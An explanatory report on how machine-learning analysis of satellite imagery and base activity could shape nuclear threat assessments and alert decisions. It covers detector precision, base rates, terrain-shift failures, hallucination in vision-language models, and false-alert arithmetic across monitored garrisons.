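# How machine-learning intelligence assessments can shape nuclear threat perception and alert decisions

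## Nuclear alerts, warning intelligence and where machine learning enters

A nuclear alert level is the readiness a government has ordered for its forces, including how quickly they could use nuclear weapons. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, most of which are not ready for immediate use. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Of these, 4,012 were on missiles or aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high operational alert, nearly all of them Russian or American, according to the Odessa Journal's account of the institute's yearly survey.

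Governments raise and lower nuclear readiness based on what they believe an adversary is doing, and much of that belief comes from intelligence agencies. These agencies now use machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples, to search satellite images for missiles, flag unusual activity at bases and score signs of preparation for an attack. This software cannot launch anything, but its errors could matter in a nuclear crisis even if no weapon system uses machine learning. A mislabelled image, for example, could lead to a wrong assessment, and a leader who raises the alert because of it changes the readiness of real weapons while an adversary is watching for such changes.

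### What changes when the level rises

The United States and Canada agreed on five "defense conditions", or DEFCONs, in 1959, after miscommunication during a joint air-defence exercise, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3*. The levels run from 5, for peacetime, to 1, which means that war is imminent. Commanders have written plans for each level and carry them out when ordered. An order may cover all US forces, a single command or one region. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, spent much of that period at DEFCON 4. *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* (Burr and Kimball, 2022) describes the worldwide move to DEFCON 3 in October 1973 as the last major one until 11 September 2001.

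A change in alert level means a lot of physical work for missile and bomber crews. When the 1973 order arrived, Bruce Blair was on duty in an underground missile launch centre in Montana. He and a fellow officer verified the message, checked that the blast doors were closed, took their launch keys and code cards out of the safes and laid them on the console, where they stayed until the alert ended. This saved a little time and, Blair said, "puts you in the right frame of mind". Off shift, the missile crews had to stay at home. On Guam, crews readied additional B-52 bombers, with fuel, nuclear bombs and war orders aboard. A bomber pilot in New Hampshire expected the next step to be dispersal, flying aircraft to other airfields so that one strike could not hit them all. At DEFCON 2, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Strategic Air Command had kept an average of 65 bombers in the air at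 any time.

Russia's armed forces have four levels of combat readiness: constant, increased, military danger and full (Luzin, *Nuclear de-escalation option*). Russia and the United States normally keep their land-based and submarine missiles on alert, but not their bombers, The Washington Times (2022) reported. A higher alert level therefore shows mainly in forces that were not already deployed: bombers without weapons aboard, submarines in port and mobile launchers in their garages. A mobile launcher, also called a transporter erector launcher (TEL), is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile. Russia has 198 of them for intercontinental missiles, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). An adversary knows where the garrisons are, but a crew can hide its launcher by driving it a few hours into a forest.

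Such changes are hard to interpret from outside. On 27 February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Vladimir Putin ordered a "special regime of combat duty". Good Authority's *Here's what high combat alert for Russia's nuclear forces means* noted that the phrase matched none of Russia's known alert levels. Reconnaissance satellites could have shown mobile missiles leaving on patrol, extra submarines at sea or weapons being loaded onto bombers, but the American and British governments reported no significant change. The next day Russia's defence minister told Putin that the control units of the missile forces, two fleets and the long-range bombers had begun duty with reinforced staff, according to Global Times' *Russia's nuclear triad put on high alert* (2022). Satellites cannot detect extra staff inside a bunker. Within the week, missile units in the Irkutsk region drove their launchers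 into the forests and submarine crews began manoeuvres in the Barents Sea, but PIR Center's *Special Mode Of Combat Duty* (2022) described both as practice.

Exercises use the same equipment as a real alert, sometimes in large quantities. According to *Russia's May 2026 Nuclear Exercise* (Schneider, 2026), eight missile submarines and "over 200 missile launchers" took part. Even outside an exercise, an image of an empty missile garage is ambiguous. A country may disperse its missiles to protect them from attack, or because it is about to attack and expects retaliation.

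### Warning of an attack, and warning before one

Strategic warning is intelligence, arriving hours to months ahead, that an adversary may be preparing to attack. Tactical warning is sensor evidence that an attack, such as a missile launch, is already under way. Official usage blurs the two. A September 2011 instruction on missile warning from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, defines strategic warning as a notification that hostilities "may be imminent". Under the instruction, this notification could come minutes or days beforehand, probably from intelligence sources. The Nautilus Institute obtained a redacted copy in 2018, and its director later published a commentary, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026). Herb Lin, who reviewed the commentary, objected that "imminent" here covers two different timescales, one of minutes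 and one of hours and days. Newer rules may since have replaced the instruction.

Most of the instruction concerns the rapid detection and reporting of missile launches. Infrared satellites look for the heat of a rocket plume, and ground radars look for the missile itself. The military requires both kinds of evidence to agree before a launch is treated as well established, a rule it calls "dual phenomenology". At regional warning units, an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, although the site commander may reduce that to one in a crisis. Regional commands face short-range missiles with very short flight times, so they accept more false reports in exchange for speed. The instruction states that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

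The well-known nuclear false alarms were failures of tactical warning. On 9 November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack got from a computer test into the live displays of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air-defence command, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The screens showed 1,400 missiles, and eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to other records at the Archive. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard, took off before word came that other warning systems had detected no launches. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip put 2s in place of zeros in routine messages. Strategic Air Command read that 2, and then 200, submarine missiles were on their way, and bomber crews started their engines. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a handful of American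 launches, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and told his superiors so. Each alarm ended quickly because other sensors showed nothing or an officer did not believe the screen.

Strategic warning has no such check, because no instrument can test a report about what a government intends the way radar can test a satellite's report of a missile in flight. The evidence builds up over days, and an early mistake can stay in the file and affect how analysts read later evidence. Strategic warning is therefore the better place to look for the influence of machine learning, although companies are also applying it to missile warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software to weed out false missile tracks for the US Space Force.

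The two kinds also affect one another. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, has argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if they had come during serious tension with Moscow, because more nervous officials might have launched bombers. A mistaken strategic warning can create such tension.

### From a satellite image to an alert

Eight stages lie between a photograph and the adversary's response. A base with mobile launchers serves here as the example.

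1. Sensor: a satellite photographs the base, with an ordinary camera or with radar.
2. Detection: a trained model marks objects in the image and labels some of them as launchers.
3. Comparison with normal activity: software sets the count against the base's pattern of life, a statistical picture of what is usual there, and flags a departure. Perhaps six launchers are out when two is typical.
4. Indicator score: indications and warning is the practice of watching a list of signs that one would expect before an attack. The missing launchers count towards one sign, and a program or an analyst combines the signs into a score, as the Soviet RYAN programme tried to do in the 1980s.
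5. All-source assessment: analysts weigh the score alongside intercepted signals, human reports and open sources, and write a judgement about what the adversary is doing.
6. Briefing: an official condenses that judgement into a page or a few minutes for a leader.
7. Alert decision: the leader, or a commander with the authority, leaves the level alone or changes it.
8. Adversary's reaction: the other side notices the change through its own sensors, and the same sequence begins there.

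Machine learning is used mostly in stages 2 to 4 and is starting to be used in stage 5. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that human analysts might miss. People carry out stages 6 and 7. American intelligence also has its own scale, the Watch Condition or WATCHCON, on which members of the defence warning system express a "degree of concern", according to a 2006 newsletter in The Intercept's *In a Nutshell* (2018). Analysts can therefore become more concerned without any bombers moving, and someone still has to decide whether that concern justifies an order.

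Officials have worried about the eighth stage for decades. After the alarms of June 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see American forces go on alert and set off a "chain reaction". According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed defence official would not rule it out and could only hope that the Soviets had equally good safeguards.

A mistake at any stage is either a false positive, which reports something that is not there, or a false negative, which fails to report something that is. The Strategic Command instruction calls these "false report" and "mission failure". Making a given detector more sensitive usually reduces false negatives and increases false positives. How likely an alarm is to be correct also depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among everything examined. Launchers are rare among all the vehicles in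 a year of satellite images, and real preparations for nuclear attack are far rarer than exercises. A system that seldom errs can therefore still produce mostly false alarms, as the formula for precision shows.

A warning system can correctly detect forces but misjudge their purpose, and a better detector would not fix that error. In March 2022, for example, a system could have correctly found launchers in the Irkutsk forests but wrongly scored them as preparation for an attack.

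### Outside the weapon, inside the decision

Designers of nuclear weapons must ensure that a weapon always functions when the proper authority orders it and never functions otherwise. US design criteria dating from 1968 limit the chance that a component failure sets off a nuclear explosion to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a crash. Engineers meet these limits with simple parts whose failures they can list and test, such as switches that close only when they receive a unique coded signal.

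A learned model offers nothing comparable. Its behaviour depends on a huge number of values set in training, and nobody can list the ways it might fail on an input unlike its training examples. Testing does not make up for this, because a model that gets 10,000 randomly chosen test images right could still, at 95 per cent confidence, have an error rate of about 3 in 10,000. Other weaknesses add to the case for keeping such models out of any function that arms or releases a weapon. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, name shortcomings in training data, tools that fit their tasks badly, and unpredictable interactions between AI systems. They also count weapon safety and security among the areas where AI could reduce risk, so the case for exclusion is stronger for arming and release than for the work around them.

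This separation stops a model's signal from reaching a weapon. It does little about an advisory output, which is a machine result that informs people but cannot itself operate a weapon or change an alert level. An advisory output goes into a report, then into a briefing, and a leader acts on the briefing. If the leader then orders a higher alert, the codes and procedures that would block an impostor correctly let the order through, because it comes from the right person in the right format.

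A June 2025 SIPRI paper argues more broadly that military AI can influence nuclear escalation from outside nuclear weapon systems, partly because an opaque recommendation can bias a decision-maker towards acting. Just over half of the nuclear-armed states have said that they intend to keep decisions on nuclear use under human control, but this commitment does not cover the information on which those decisions are based. SIPRI's researchers call such indirect effects "relatively underexplored", and they describe mechanisms more than actual cases.

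An alert raised in error also creates a risk before any adversary responds to it. Advocates of taking American missiles off high alert have long argued that advanced readiness and a false launch warning are most dangerous in combination. Forces that had moved to a higher alert level because of a bad assessment would be closer to launching if a faulty chip then produced a false warning.

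## Finding missile launchers in satellite images

Most modern detectors, the programs that mark objects in an image, are neural networks trained on labelled examples. Intelligence agencies publish little about how often their detectors are wrong. The best open evidence comes from the University of Missouri, where researchers searched part of south-east China for surface-to-air missile sites. These sites defend against aircraft and matter less here than nuclear launchers, but a search for either follows the same steps. The researchers also knew how many sites there were to find.

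### From training images to a ranked list

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) reports the first search. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) describes a repeat of it with a newer network. The researchers began with images of 101 missile sites elsewhere in China. To show the network similar countryside without missiles, they added 404 images of the ground five kilometres to the north, south, east and west of those sites. A hundred sites is very few for training a neural network, so they started with one already trained on ordinary photographs. They also made 9,504 variants of each training image, for instance by rotating it or shifting it slightly.

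The search area covered about 90,000 square kilometres. Software cut the images into 19.7 million squares, or chips, each about 300 metres across. Neighbouring chips overlapped by 75 per cent, so that a site on the edge of one chip would lie near the middle of another. The network gave every chip a score between 0 and 1, and the software discarded those below 0.9, which left 2,079. A real site usually produces high scores in several neighbouring chips, so the software grouped nearby detections into 354 candidate sites. It then ranked the candidates by the total score of each group, so that an analyst could start with the strongest.

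All 16 known sites in the area were among the 354 candidates. The other 338 were false positives, so precision, the share of positive reports that are correct, was about 4.5 per cent.

A list like that can still save a lot of work. The 2017 search produced about 2,100 candidates, which people reviewed in an average of 42 minutes, 81 times faster than searching all the imagery by eye. A Missouri thesis, *Application of deep convolutional neural networks to automatic feature/object detection*, reported that the two methods were equally accurate. The assisted search also found two newer sites, which the team added to its list of known sites. SpaceNews compared the search area with North Korea, which is only about a third larger.

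Reviewing 2,100 candidates in 42 minutes works out to an average of 1.2 seconds each. People can work that fast because a missile site is large and has a distinctive layout, often a ring of launch pads joined by a road. They can reject a false positive in about a second. Deciding whether a long vehicle under a tree carried a missile would take longer.

### Why an accurate detector can be mostly wrong

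Precision depends on three numbers. The detection rate, r, is the share of real objects that the detector reports. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of empty chips that it reports anyway. The base rate, π, is the share of all chips that really contain the object. Then:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The top line counts the correct reports and the bottom line counts all reports, correct and false.

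Before the China search, Cannaday and colleagues tested their network on training images they had held back. It detected 99 per cent of the missile sites and wrongly reported sites in 0.25 per cent of the empty images, or one missed site and one false alarm. One in five of the held-back images showed a site, so π was 0.2, and the formula gives a precision of 99 per cent.

Sites were much rarer in the search area, so π was much smaller. With 75 per cent overlap, any point on the ground falls in about 16 chips, so the 16 sites appeared in roughly 256 of the 19.7 million chips, or 13 in a million. With r and f unchanged, the formula gives a precision of 0.5 per cent, or about 250 correct chips and 49,000 false ones.

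The real scan produced fewer false positives than this. Only 2,079 chips passed the 0.9 threshold, so the false-positive rate in the field was at most about 1 in 9,500. The earlier estimate was imprecise because it rested on a single false alarm in 404 images. Even at the lower rate, 95 per cent of the final candidates were wrong.

In a more general example, Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a detector with 99 per cent accuracy would make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres of half-metre imagery, using image chips 64 metres wide that overlap by half. A simple count of the chips implies closer to 98,000 errors. They warn that so many errors lead to "error fatigue" and turn analysts against the software.

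Raising the threshold would remove some false positives but also lose some real sites. The team found it better to check each candidate for the parts of a missile site. They trained separate detectors for launch pads, missiles, launchers and groups of launchers, using thousands of examples from sites outside the search area. They ran these detectors around each of the 354 candidates, and a small neural network combined the results.

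| Method | Real sites found | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site detector alone | 16 of 16 | 338 | 4.5% |
| With parts, keeping every real site | 16 of 16 | 39 | 29.1% |
| With parts, best balance of precision and detection | 15 of 16 | 11 | 57.7% |

Checking the parts reduced errors by 88 per cent without missing a site. A different setting reduced them by 96 per cent but missed one site. Whether 28 fewer false positives are worth one missed site depends on what the list is for, and the team notes that people searching for something very rare often prefer to accept the extra false positives. The results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team tried more than 200 combinations of parts and methods and reported the best of them on the same 16 sites. The best combination might do less well in another region.

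The launcher detector on its own improved the ranking more than any other part. But some of its success may have come from detecting launch pads, which a nuclear missile launcher in a forest would not have around it. When the team trained versions that treated an empty pad as a counterexample, those versions generally found fewer of the real sites. The team suggests that this in effect trained the detector to disregard the pad and look for the launcher, which is smaller.

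### What makes a mobile launcher harder

The first difficulty is that launchers are small. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) estimates from photographs that the launcher for China's DF-31, a long-range nuclear missile, is 18 metres long and 2.5 metres wide. In half-metre imagery, it would cover about 36 by 5 pixels. After the first study, Curt Davis, who directs the Missouri centre, told the journalist Jeremy Hsu that it was an "open question" how well such networks would work on smaller objects, including mobile missile launchers.

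A launcher also looks like other vehicles. Li took its width of 2.5 metres from the Chinese standard for semi-trailers and estimated its weight at 55.7 tonnes, just under the limit for ordinary roads. He suspected that the designers had accepted a smaller warhead and a shorter range so that the missile could travel on those roads. If he was right, the launcher is about the size and weight of a large lorry, and many lorries use the same roads.

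*Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (Pritt, 2020) reports this problem with construction equipment. A detector for excavators found 89 per cent of them with a precision of 81 per cent, and many of its false positives were ground graders, which look similar from above. After Pritt retrained it with 83 examples of graders as a separate category, it found 95 per cent of excavators with a precision of 91 per cent. This improvement required knowing which vehicle was causing the confusion and having pictures of it. An agency looking for launchers would need pictures of the similar-looking tankers, cranes and heavy trucks in each country it watches.

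Detectors have few examples of nuclear launchers to learn from. Pritt used xView, a public collection of satellite images with about 600,000 labelled objects, including 210,938 small cars but only 55 helicopters. American defence agencies sponsored a contest on the same collection, and the winning programs scored no more than 30 per cent on a standard measure of finding, identifying and locating objects. Detectors have improved in the several years since, but better software doesn't increase the number of nuclear launchers available to photograph. Russia has 198 launchers for intercontinental missiles, and they spend much of their time in garages.

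Secrecy makes the shortage worse. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, writes in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that useful images are spread across different classification levels and organisations. She adds that the rules often keep developers from the data they need to retrain a model when an adversary changes its equipment. The NGA has planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling data, according to a report on its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page. Developers can also create artificial examples. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) used an image generator with prompts for military vehicles in mud, snow, fog and poor-quality surveillance footage. Such images can vary the weather and the background, but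 they cannot supply details of a new launcher that nobody has photographed.

Crews also hide their vehicles. Li cites Chinese reports of launchers under nets that distort their heat signature, and an adversary can add decoys. Even without nets or decoys, a satellite has to be overhead at the right moment, and cameras need daylight and a clear sky. A concrete structure will still be there on the next pass, which is how Reuters could report on the pads described in Torode, Chen and Kawoosa's *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (2026), but a launcher may have moved. At 20 kilometres an hour, the speed Li assumed for poor roads in uneven terrain, it could be up to 60 kilometres away after three hours. A circle of that radius covers about 11,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area in which Cannaday and colleagues expected 88,000 errors. The launcher has to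 keep to roads and tracks, which reduces the area to search, but it still has to be distinguished from the other trucks on them.

### Unfamiliar terrain

Radar satellites can produce images through cloud and in darkness because they send out radio waves and build the image from the echoes, a technique known as synthetic aperture radar. Neural networks now correctly identify about 99 per cent of the military vehicles in MSTAR, a collection of radar images from the 1990s that is the standard test for this task.

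The test is easier than it sounds. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) lists a single serial number for each of its 11 targets, so the training and test images show the same individual T-72 tank from angles two degrees apart. Most older collections also come from open scenes such as grassland, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced a larger set with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings.

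Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much networks rely on those surroundings. He blacked out the vehicle in every image and trained a network to identify the missing vehicle from what was left. It was right 73.3 per cent of the time on MSTAR, where guessing would give 10 per cent, and 63.3 per cent of the time on the newer set, where guessing would give 2.5 per cent. The network had learned which patches of ground went with which vehicles.

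That shortcut fails when the ground changes. Shaya trained a network on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, and its accuracy was 96.8 per cent on new images of the same terrain. In cities, factories and woodland, accuracy fell to 22.8 per cent. It rose to 30.8 per cent when he removed the background, leaving only the vehicle, so the background had been misleading the network. But most of the loss remained, so the background explains only part of the failure. A larger model, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, did not solve the problem either.

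Accuracy also depended on the viewing angle. It was between 83 and 89 per cent at the angles used in training, but averaged 57 per cent when the radar looked down at an angle 15 degrees away from the nearest training angle, and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Shaya also gave the network images of most vehicle types at the test angle but left out a few. At a gap of 45 degrees, it recognised the missing types only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when it had no images of any type at that angle. It mostly mistook them for types it had examples of. An agency is likely to have radar images of common trucks from every angle and of an adversary's newest launcher from very few, so a network would tend to misclassify the launcher as a truck.

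These experiments used civilian vehicles, and the network had to sort objects that someone had already located into 40 known types. An agency's detector may do better with more data and an option to report "unknown". Still, the gap between 96.8 and 22.8 per cent is a good reason to ask where a detector was tested before trusting its reported accuracy. In a crisis, launchers may move from the bases that agencies photograph every week to places that rarely appear in the training data.

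Some developers now want vision-language models, which can describe an image in words and answer an analyst's questions about it. These models can also hallucinate, which means they describe things that the image does not show. For overhead imagery, *RSHallu* (2026) set out a way to measure hallucination, and *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) proposed a way to reduce it. A model can hallucinate even when it finds the right location. In one example from *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026), three versions of a model all chose the correct place in an image, but some of their explanations contained interpretations that nobody could verify from the picture. At a missile base, a model might mark a launcher correctly but add, without support from the image, that its crew is preparing to fire.

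General vision-language models also do not yet match specialised detectors on radar images. In Shaya's early tests, two of them, used without retraining, performed much worse than ordinary networks he had trained for the task. The MSTAR question-answering project trains its model on captions such as "T-72, a tracked medium main battle tank". If such a model misidentifies the vehicle, the rest of the caption will also be wrong, but it will read as fluently as a correct one.

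### Can anyone keep track of them?

Finding a launcher in one image is easier than following it for days, and experts disagree about whether the United States or any other country can track launchers for that long. They mostly debate whether an attacker could destroy mobile missiles before their crews fired them, but the dispute also affects how much a leader can trust a report that launchers have moved.

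Long and Green, who are among the optimists about tracking, argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that most analysts have underrated American intelligence. Their case relies more on radio than on images. A launcher for an intercontinental missile travels with a command vehicle, a supply vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and the crews and guards radio one another and headquarters. An agency that listens for years can learn which sites a unit uses. The vehicles' weight also makes tracking easier, since few roads could support the Soviet SS-25, which weighed more than 100 tons. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) likewise describes major powers as increasingly able to destroy moving missiles.

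Sceptics often point to the 1991 Gulf War, when American-led forces flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. Long and Green call this a poor comparison. Nobody had mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand, and the crews used couriers and landlines, which left few radio signals to intercept. A Scud was also less than half the weight of an SS-25. These are fair points, but the evidence of success elsewhere is thin. Much of what the United States achieved against Soviet mobile missiles is still secret, and Long and Green acknowledge that the exact results are unknown.

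Li reached a different conclusion by analysing the geometry of a planned American system of 21 radar satellites. The radar would detect moving vehicles by the shift in frequency of their echoes, so it would lose a launcher that stopped. It would also lose a launcher moving at right angles to its line of sight, for 36 to 100 seconds if the launcher kept going straight. It would lose a launcher at some point in almost every turn, and at a busy junction it might then be unable to tell the launcher from other traffic. Three-storey buildings along a road would cut the chance of detection to about one in four, and trees lining a road would cut it to almost zero.

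Li also calculated the effect of covering the launcher with a box whose flat, slightly tilted sides would reflect most of the radar signal away from the satellite. A radar of fixed power has a shorter detection range for objects with weaker echoes, so each satellite would cover less ground and the system would need more of them. By his figures, reducing the launcher's effective reflecting area from 10 square metres to 2 would raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 50, and reducing the area to 0.2 square metres would raise the number to 200.

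*Hide and Seek* (MacDonald, 2021), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used simulated satellites and model attacks to test whether satellite tracking could threaten mobile missiles. Tracking the launchers required 50 or more radar satellites, which would cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. MacDonald found that the system would be vulnerable to countermeasures the other side already had or could acquire cheaply, and judged it unlikely to pose a serious threat to mobile missiles.

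These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Li and MacDonald asked what radar satellites could do, while Long and Green also relied on radio intercepts, drones and years of watching. The one plain factual disagreement is about the launcher's weight. Li put the DF-31 launcher at about 56 tonnes, light enough for ordinary roads, whereas Long and Green say the later DF-31A and its launcher weigh roughly as much as the SS-25. At the higher weight, there would be far fewer roads to watch.

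The formula for precision shows why a second source helps so much. Suppose one launcher is somewhere in 90,000 square kilometres, and a detector covers the area with the same number of chips, the same r and the same f as in the Missouri test. Precision would be about 0.03 per cent. If an intercepted radio signal narrowed the search to 90 square kilometres, the base rate would rise a thousandfold and precision to about 24 per cent, with no change to the detector. This works only if the signal is genuine and came from the launcher.

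The sceptics' findings also matter for warning. A disarming attack requires continuous tracking, but a warning analyst may draw conclusions from a few images taken hours apart. If a launcher drops out of view, the analyst cannot tell from the gap in coverage whether it has parked under trees or is moving to a firing position.

### What agencies use now

NGA Maven is the main American system for automatic detection in imagery. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and the NGA took charge of the imagery work in January 2023. The software detects and identifies objects in images and video, and directs analysts to unusual activity. According to Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025), it had 20,000 active users by May 2025, more than four times as many as in March 2024. A separate product, the Maven Smart System, combines imagery with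 many other kinds of information.

The NGA says that Maven has helped its models match or exceed human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but it gives no figures. Public sources also don't make clear how well Maven finds nuclear launchers. An article that DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, republished as *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* described a classified US military effort to use AI to find mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere and to help anticipate launches.

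Despite the number of users, American agencies still rely mainly on people to go through images, according to Pierson. In her paper, published in August 2026 with information up to January, she blames institutions more than technology. Analysts are personally responsible for their judgements and have little guidance on what to do with a machine's confidence score. Approval procedures freeze a model at one version while the equipment it has to recognise keeps changing. She considers the technology mature and thinks China has spread it more widely through its forces, even where individual Chinese systems are less advanced.

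"Mature" is a fair description for some targets. Defence Security Asia's *Chinese AI Startup Made US F-22 Stealth Jets Visible* reported that the Chinese company MizarVision published software-labeled satellite images of American forces in the Middle East before American strikes on Iran began in February 2026. According to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*, the images showed 11 F-22 fighters at an Israeli air base about a day before the operation. But those aircraft were in the open at a known airfield. Shaya's results give less reason for confidence about finding a truck-sized launcher in woodland, and Pierson herself notes that telling one model of tank from another takes detailed labels that are hard to obtain and keep current.

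Other governments are also adopting such software. Poland's military has bought a program that automatically analyses radar images, according to Adamowski (2026) in *Germany, Poland tap SATIM to analyze military satellite imagery*. Kong (2026) reported in *China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting* that Chinese researchers have announced a system they say chooses its own tools for analysing satellite images and works around problems without human help.

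Pierson wants the United States to go further and have software search images first by default, and require a justification for searching manually. This would let analysts spend their time on the images that matter most. Analysts who check a list of candidates can reject false positives, as people did in the Missouri study at a rate of about one per second. But a launcher that the software missed would not be on the list, and under Pierson's proposal, usually nobody would search the rest of the image.

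## Deciding that activity at a missile base is unusual

Once a detector has counted the launchers outside their garages, someone has to know whether that count is normal for the base. Four launchers outside might be routine at one garrison but unheard of at another. Change detection compares images of the same place taken at different times and marks the differences. Establishing a pattern of life requires a longer record, or baseline, of how many vehicles stand outside, how often garage doors open, how much traffic passes the gate and how many radio signals the unit sends. Software alerts an analyst when the day's activity differs from the baseline by more than a set amount.

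### Building a baseline

*GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a change detector developed for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The detector searches almost eight years of satellite images for large construction projects. In the first pass, a neural network scores every 10-metre pixel for signs of construction, and the software keeps areas between 7,200 square metres and 8 square kilometres where the score ever exceeds 0.375. A second pass examines those areas with 2-metre pixels and distinguishes site preparation from active construction.

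The design would suit a field of missile silos, which takes years to build, but not mobile launchers. In the first pass, the software merges a year of each satellite's images into one. That removes clouds, but it would also remove a launcher that left its garage for three days.

Tracking movement requires frequent images, which tend to be coarse. The company Planet photographs nearly all of the Earth's land every day with 3-metre pixels. At that resolution, the DF-31 launcher that Li measured would be six pixels long and less than one pixel wide. *Vehicle Vectors and Traffic Patterns from Planet Imagery* (Van Etten, 2024), a study from Planet itself, found that these images do not show individual parked vehicles. Fast vehicles can be detected because the satellite records each colour a fraction of a second apart, so a moving truck appears in a slightly different place in each colour. The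 effect becomes visible at about 50 kilometres an hour. A launcher crossing rough ground at 20 kilometres an hour would shift by only about a pixel and a half.

Van Etten's detector had an F1 score of only 0.49 for moving trucks. F1 combines precision with the detection rate, and a perfect detector scores 1. The detector's total truck count was still within 7 per cent of the true number, because missed trucks and false positives largely cancelled out. A mediocre detector can provide a usable baseline as long as its errors stay the same from day to day. In central Khartoum, daily counts of moving vehicles changed noticeably in mid-April 2023, when civil war broke out in Sudan. But a city has thousands of vehicles, while a garrison may have only a few launchers, too few for errors to cancel out reliably.

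The simplest anomaly score is:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is today's measurement, such as the number of launchers outside. The baseline, μ, is the average measurement on comparable days, and the standard deviation, σ, is how far measurements typically fall from that average. A score of 0 means today's measurement is average, and a score of 3 means it is three standard deviations above average.

Suppose that two launchers are usually out and σ is 1.4. On a day with six out, z is about 2.9. Small counts do not follow a bell curve. If launchers came and went independently, the count would follow a Poisson distribution, and six or more would be out on about one day in 60. Real launchers travel in convoys, so high counts are probably more common than that. An analyst who assumed a bell curve would expect six or more launchers to be out less than once a year.

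The choice of "comparable days" also matters. *An Early Warning System Based on Syndromic Surveillance* describes how Italian health authorities watched for outbreaks in migrant centres by comparing each day with the average of the previous seven. Such a short baseline adapts quickly, but it also hides slow changes. If crews moved one more launcher out each week, each week would look much like the one before. A baseline of several years would catch the build-up but become outdated when the base got a new unit or another row of garages. *Adaptive Block-Based Change-Point Detection for Sparse Spatially Clustered Data* (2025) reports similar problems at Iran's Natanz nuclear site, where clouds produced extreme readings and the normal appearance of the ground shifted over four and a half years.

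### Forty garrisons, every day

Even a well-built baseline produces false alerts, and they add up when software checks many places. Suppose an agency checks 40 garrisons daily and sets the thresholds so that each garrison has a 1 per cent chance of triggering an alert on an ordinary day. Its 14,600 checks a year would produce about 146 false alerts. The chance of at least one on any given day would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33 per cent.

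If each garrison's errors are independent of the others', several will sometimes coincide:

| Garrisons with a false alert on the same day | How often |
|---|---|
| At least one | 121 days a year |
| At least two | 22 days a year |
| At least three | About 3 days a year |
| At least five | Once in 56 years |

So about three times a year, three or more bases would appear to be doing something unusual on the same day, even though nothing had happened at any of them.

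The agency could raise its thresholds to reduce false alerts. To get only one a year across all 40 garrisons, it would need a false-alert rate of about 0.007 per cent at each. On a bell curve, that means raising the threshold for z from 2.3 to 3.8. At the garrison in the example, the software would then issue an alert only when at least eight launchers were out, instead of six. The agency would also need to check more than launchers. Separate 1 per cent tests for vehicles, doors, traffic and signals would produce 584 false alerts a year, but the agency could reduce that number by combining the signs into one score.

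No intelligence agency appears to have published its false-alert rate for missile bases, but health agencies are more open about the same kind of system. In England, software checks more than 12,000 daily series of medical data, such as the number of helpline calls about fever. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) reports that the software raises about 100 alarms a day, of which one in a thousand needs public-health action. The designers accept this many alarms because they do not want to miss an outbreak.

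A stricter threshold does not eliminate false alarms if there are enough tests. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes a system that monitored deaths at 135 English hospital trusts in 122 categories of diagnosis and treatment. Each combination of trust and category had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, but chance alone could have produced up to 17 alerts a year and up to 19 per cent of all the alerts in the study.

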